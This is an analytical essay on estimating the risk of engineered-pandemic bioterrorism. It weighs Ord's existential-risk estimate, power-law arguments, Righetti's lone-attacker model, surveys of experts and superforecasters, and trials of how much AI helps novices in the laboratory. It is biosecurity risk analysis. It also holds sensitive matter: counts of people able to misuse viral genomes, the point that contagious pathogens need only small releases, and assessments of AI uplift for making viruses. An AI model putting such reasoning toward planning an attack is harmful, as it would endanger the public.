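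### What 50 years without a catastrophe shows

Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe has been constant at 1 in 30 per century. The chance of getting through 50 years without one is then the square root of 29/30, or about 98.3%. If there were no risk, the chance would be 100%. If you started out thinking these two views were equally likely, 50 years without a catastrophe should lower your confidence in the 1 in 30 estimate from 50% to 49.6%.

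Even that small drop is too large. Ord thinks the danger is growing with technology, so his view implies a lower risk for the past 50 years than for the next 50. Kallenborn and Ackerman also point out that nobody would be left to study a successful attempt at extinction, so the absence of one from the record is partly guaranteed.

The absence of mid-sized attacks could be much stronger evidence. If death tolls follow Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, attacks that kill at least 5,000 people should be 1,000 times as common as attacks that kill at least 5 billion. If the whole 1 in 30 also comes from deliberate attacks, and any attack that kills 5 billion people ends civilisation for good, we should have seen about 17 attacks with at least 5,000 deaths in the past 50 years. There have been none, and the probability of that happening by chance would be less than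 1 in 10 million. If only a tenth of attacks with 5 billion deaths are existential catastrophes, the expected number rises to about 170.

So Ord's estimate can't be right if that power law has held throughout and still holds. A much flatter curve would reduce the conflict, but then the exponent of 0.5 would have to be badly wrong. The other possibility is that small and very large attacks have different causes. The missing mid-sized attacks are evidence about the largest ones only if both come from the same sorts of people using the same sorts of methods, with the largest being the few that went unusually well for the attackers.

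### Attacks unlike any before

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics early, argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) that the causes of future attacks will differ from those of past ones. He concedes that it is a strong claim to say a biological attack could soon kill everyone, given how small past ones have been. But he argues that creating a pandemic takes less and less knowledge, talent and money, so more graduate students could do it each year, and he expects future AI models to help people with much less training.

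The other change is in who attacks. Terrorists usually use fear as a political tool, whereas Kaufman has in mind people who believe the world would be better without humans, perhaps for the sake of animals or to end suffering. A small attack would cause suffering without bringing their goal closer, so they would have no reason to carry one out. Counting small attacks would therefore give no warning of a major one.

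This explains why such people would not choose a small attack, but not why they would never cause one by failing. An attempt to kill everyone that only partly succeeds is still a mid-sized attack. Ending civilisation is very hard, so early attempts would presumably fall short more often than not. If Kaufman is right about motives, the lack of such failures suggests that these people do not yet have the means, and the record so far cannot show what they would do with them. The record would become more informative if many people had the means for decades and nothing happened.

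Contagion is the other reason to expect future death tolls to break from past ones. Peeter Laas, a gene technologist who spent 13 years on an EU member state's biological advisory board, argued under Thorstad's post that a home-made weapon would never cause more than a regional incident without a large and sophisticated delivery system. That is why the Soviet Union stockpiled anthrax and smallpox by the ton. Kaufman replied that a contagious pathogen needs only a small release. Laas's argument holds for sarin and anthrax, but not for a disease that patients pass on. If ten people are infected and the total doubles with each round of infection, it passes 8 billion after 30 rounds.

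Real outbreaks slow down long before that, as people become immune or avoid each other. Kaufman worries about diseases that would get round these defences by spreading too fast to stop or by infecting most people long before they fall ill. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that natural pathogens tend to become less deadly as they become more transmissible, but that an engineered one might not. They still judge the likelihood of existential terrorism "extremely low" in the near to medium term, because it would take skills and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group.

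Snyder-Beattie, whose power-law figures Thorstad uses against Ord, has more recently taken a position close to Kaufman's. He agrees that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble, and thinks the main reason is technical difficulty. Leaving aside AI systems acting on their own, he attributes about 80% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity to non-state attackers, 15% to states and 5% to accidents by civilian scientists. He does not give the total risk, so these shares neither support nor undermine Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. He has also moved closer to Thorstad on direct extinction, as he now doubts that a pathogen would kill everyone directly. He expects most of the existential risk to come from indirect routes, such as a death toll so high that the survivors could not rebuild an industrial society.

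### Why so few people try

People who work in laboratories tend to explain the short record of attacks differently. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of practical experience, who said biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it reaches, and vaccinating their own side first would give the plan away. For almost any ordinary purpose, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those alternatives easier too, so it does not yet change the choice much.

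This explains well why most terrorists have ignored biology, but it does not apply to the attackers Kaufman describes, who have no particular target and no side to protect. Thorstad also quotes a bioweapons specialist who concluded that 20 years of Soviet work had not produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even one battle. This point has the same limitation, because armies need weapons they can control and someone who wants to kill everyone does not.

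The practitioners' other explanation is that the work is difficult, though they disagree widely about how many people could do it. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skills and resources to misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students. He reduced this to 6,000 to 10,000 after allowing for skills and equipment, and estimated that including industry would multiply the total by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He assumed that one in ten knows how to turn an assembled genome into a live virus, that one in ten laboratories has the right equipment, and that one person in 100 could work there unsupervised for long enough. That leaves 40 to 70 people. They disagreed mainly about how hard it is to produce the live virus and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory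 at night.

If Sharkey is right, thousands of people could attempt an attack and apparently none has, so the motive must be rare among them. How reassuring this is depends on how large the pool becomes. Suppose that 10,000 people had the ability for ten years and nobody used it. The usual statistical rule for events that have never happened would put the upper limit at three attempts per 100,000 people a year. A pool 1,000 times larger, at the low end of what Ord suggested, could then produce as many as 300 attempts a year, though the true number could be zero. If Montague is right, the upper limit on the rate is higher still, because so few people have had the opportunity.

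The evidence on how fast the pool is growing has already changed once. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a December 2024 review in which researchers at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. By April 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its models were close to being able to make bioterrorist attacks substantially more likely and more frequent. Olvera thinks the gap between written instructions and laboratory work still limits what AI can do for an attacker, but expects that robotics and automated laboratories could narrow it.

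## Forecasts that rely on expert judgement

No terrorist has yet started an epidemic that kept spreading, so some forecasters use methods other than extrapolating from past attacks. They break an attack into stages and estimate each one from whatever evidence suits it, or they ask well-informed people directly for a probability. Both methods can account for changes that past attacks don't reflect, such as better AI, but many of the resulting numbers are opinions.

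### Righetti's model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI policy institute GovAI, estimates the chance that a lone attacker will use an engineered virus to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti counts a group of up to five people as a lone attacker if it takes no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. Aum was too large to qualify.

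The model multiplies six inputs. The first four depend on how much scientific training people have:

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a good laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who could also manage it in secret | 65% | 26% | 26% |
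| *Capable people (product of the rows above)* | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| *Chance of a successful release per year* | 0.6% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

The last row adds up to just under 0.8% a year, or one release every 130 years. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, which brings the annual risk to 0.15%. To allow for uncertainty, he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each input from a range, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 1.4%.

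If an epidemic takes off, he expects it to kill 2.5 million people on average. Multiplying that by 0.15% gives 3,750 expected deaths a year. His published figure is 2,000 because he reports the median of his simulations, and a few simulations with very high death tolls pull the mean well above it. If the results are roughly log-normal, the mean is 8,000 or more.

The evidence behind these inputs varies widely. The number of people comes from official statistics on degrees and wealth. The laboratory success rates are mostly expert opinion, because Righetti knew of no public study that had measured how well novices do such work. For the third input, he looked at how often terrorist plots, attempts to assassinate American presidents and large robberies succeed, and adjusted the result by judgement. The estimate of the chance that a virus spreads comes largely from private conversations with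 experts, and he left out some details for security reasons. The death toll is based on natural epidemics.

Righetti used past bioterrorism mainly to estimate how many people would attempt an attack. His calculation does not include the number of people bioterrorists have killed. A search of old cases found about two science graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, which he converted to 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Americans have tried to kill their president at about ten times that rate. He chose 0.03 for graduates, which is between the two rates.

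About three quarters of the baseline risk comes from biology PhDs, so the baseline depends heavily on how many of them are capable. Righetti assumes the world has about 3.5 times as many as the United States, which implies roughly 5,600 capable Americans with biology PhDs. That is close to the lower end of Matt Sharkey's estimate for Olvera but about 100 times Michael Montague's, so the baseline is far too high if Montague is right.

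### Adding capable AI

In Righetti's main AI scenario, AI models help people make an influenza virus and plan an attack. He raised the laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% for science graduates and from 20% to 40% for PhDs. He also doubled the share of people without PhDs who would try, because an easier project attracts more people. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual risk rises only sevenfold, to about 1%, because PhDs were the largest source of risk and their success rate only doubles. Expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, he estimates an annual risk of 1.3% and 52,000 expected deaths a year.

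Much of the increase comes from raising ability and willingness together. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness, to one attempt per million people. They exceeded 100,000 when he raised both.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and made their own estimates. The experts included Gary Ackerman, who co-wrote *Existential Terrorism*, and Rocco Casagrande, the owner of Gryphon Scientific. The median reviewer put the annual risk at 0.1%, rising to 0.6% with capable AI. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 8,000. These estimates are only weak confirmation of Righetti's figures, because the reviewers had read a draft that included them. The reviewers also disagreed so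 widely that, for some inputs, one reviewer's 90% range lay entirely above another's.

### Comparing the model with the record

Bioterrorists killed five people between 1972 and 2014, or about 0.12 a year. Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year is about 17,000 times higher. Yet if the annual risk of such an epidemic has been 0.15% all along, the chance of going 50 years without one is about 93%.

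Both statements hold because nearly all the expected deaths come from an event that happens about once in 670 years. As with a tail exponent of 0.5, most 50-year periods would not include the rare event that accounts for most of the average. They would contain only the smaller attacks that the model leaves out.

Fifty years without an epidemic doesn't rule out even the top of Righetti's range. At 1.4% a year, the chance of no epidemic in fifty years is still 49%. As with Ord's estimate, the real test is even weaker, because the model implies that the risk was lower in the past.

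Failed attempts provide a better check. If people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, Righetti's figures imply about 18 attempts by science graduates in 30 years, and 60 by people with less training. He found about two graduates who came anywhere near qualifying. He thinks many plots never become public, and some specialists told him that more than 30 times as many Americans intend to use ricin each year as are recorded. If about one attempt in nine becomes public, the 18 implied attempts by graduates would match the two he found. People with little chance of success may also be less inclined to try. If neither explanation holds, his estimate of willingness is several times too high.

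### Asking people for a probability

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

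The experts thought precautions could cancel most of the increase. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, but 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These forecasts are not independent of Righetti's model, since he helped run the survey and used some of its results as inputs to the model.

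An earlier tournament by the same institute, published in 2023, covered much worse outcomes. It had about 170 participants, half of them superforecasters and half experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts and then discussed them with others of the same type. Finally, the organisers brought superforecasters and experts together to debate and revise their forecasts again. The two groups still disagreed by a factor of 100 about extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an article on the tournament's results.

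| Event | Period | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people | in 2028 | similar to the experts' | 0.3% |

More than 1% of humanity is over 80 million people, so the second row describes an epidemic at least 800 times as deadly as the minimum in the third. The two rows also cover different periods. If the risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people stayed at 0.3% a year, it would add up to about 20% by 2100.

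Judging by the medians, the two groups in the tournament disagreed mostly about whether a disaster, once begun, would end in extinction. The experts' probability that an engineered pathogen would kill 1% of humanity was about four times the superforecasters'. But the experts' figures imply that about one in three such disasters would end in extinction, compared with one in 80 for the superforecasters. The experts' answers also fit together poorly, because they expected fewer attacks with at least 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did but gave a higher probability to attacks hundreds of times deadlier.

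Both groups' medians are lower than Ord's 1 in 30, though his figure includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. The superforecasters' median of 1 in 10,000 is below even the 1 in 3,000 that Thorstad's remarks imply, and close to the 1 in 7,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated for terrorism from a power law.

### Who answered

*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that these samples are too small or too biased to represent the field. In the 2023 tournament, 42% of the 80 experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on causes related to existential risk. According to the post, the experts' biology forecasts came from 12 graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. For the 2025 study, the researchers invited 1,500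 experts and only 46 finished, perhaps because the invitation warned that it would take five to 15 hours.

The post gives more weight to a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited biosecurity specialists took part. They were considerably worried about engineered pathogens and slightly more worried about natural ones. Even this survey is weak evidence of what biologists in general think, because people who aren't worried about biological threats are less likely to become biosecurity specialists.

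People who already worry about engineered pandemics are probably more willing to spend 15 hours on a survey about them. If so, the surveys overstate how worried experts are and can't refute Thorstad's claim that most experts are sceptical. But a biased sample doesn't show that he is right, and his own evidence came from about a dozen people. Nobody has yet surveyed a large, representative group of virologists and biosecurity specialists.

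### How earlier forecasts turned out

In a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. The chlorine bombings in Iraq began the next year, but whether they count is debatable because the explosions caused the deaths. Either way, a single 50% forecast can't be badly wrong, so this one is a poor test of the experts' judgement.

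The astronomer Martin Rees made a bolder prediction. He bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. No attack came close to that number. Covid-19 caused more than a million casualties, but it would count only if it came from a laboratory, and its origin is still disputed. Pinker was right about terrorism, but that is only weak evidence against the more cautious forecasts. Even if the risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths were 0.3% a year, there would be a 94% chance of going 20 years without one.

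Forecasts about AI can be checked much sooner. Most participants in the 2025 study by Williams and colleagues thought AI would not match the top virologists on the problem-solving test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

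Answering questions about experiments is different from helping a beginner do them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether AI models give beginners that help. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that resembles making a virus, using a harmless one. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

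Participants had access to the leading models of summer 2025, with safety filters switched off: Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. They gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people with AI tended to get further before failing, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

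So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Righetti, one of the senior authors, had assumed a gain of ten percentage points in his AI scenario. The upper end of the trial's margin of error is a gain of about 11 points, so the result makes his scenario unlikely for mid-2025 models but does not quite exclude it.

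It is also unclear how well the trial represents real attackers. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and some of the tasks were easier than the real work, but they had only eight weeks, and only four hours of training in how to use AI. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Righetti wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. The trials also can't measure how many people would want to attack, which is one of the most uncertain inputs in Righetti's model.

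Most forecasters had expected AI to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of beginners would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated beginners the most, with 30% and 40%. This is a reason to be careful with the laboratory success rates in Righetti's model.

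The same forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. After learning the result of the trial, they lowered it to 0.2%. Both figures are far below the 1.5% that experts in the earlier study predicted for a world in which AI matched top virologists, although o3 had done so months before. The two surveys had different participants, but people may also overestimate how much a piece of news will change their minds. If so, forecasts that assume a new AI capability will tend to exaggerate the increase in risk.

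More recent work suggests that the trial's result may not last. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding participants back. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. On tasks done entirely on a computer, people with limited biology training already perform at or above expert level with AI, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

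Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that inexperience was never a strong defence because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. An eight-week trial in which about 94% of beginners failed is evidence against this, though a determined attacker might spend much longer.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected, after seeing the first result, that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, those forecasts are probably too low.
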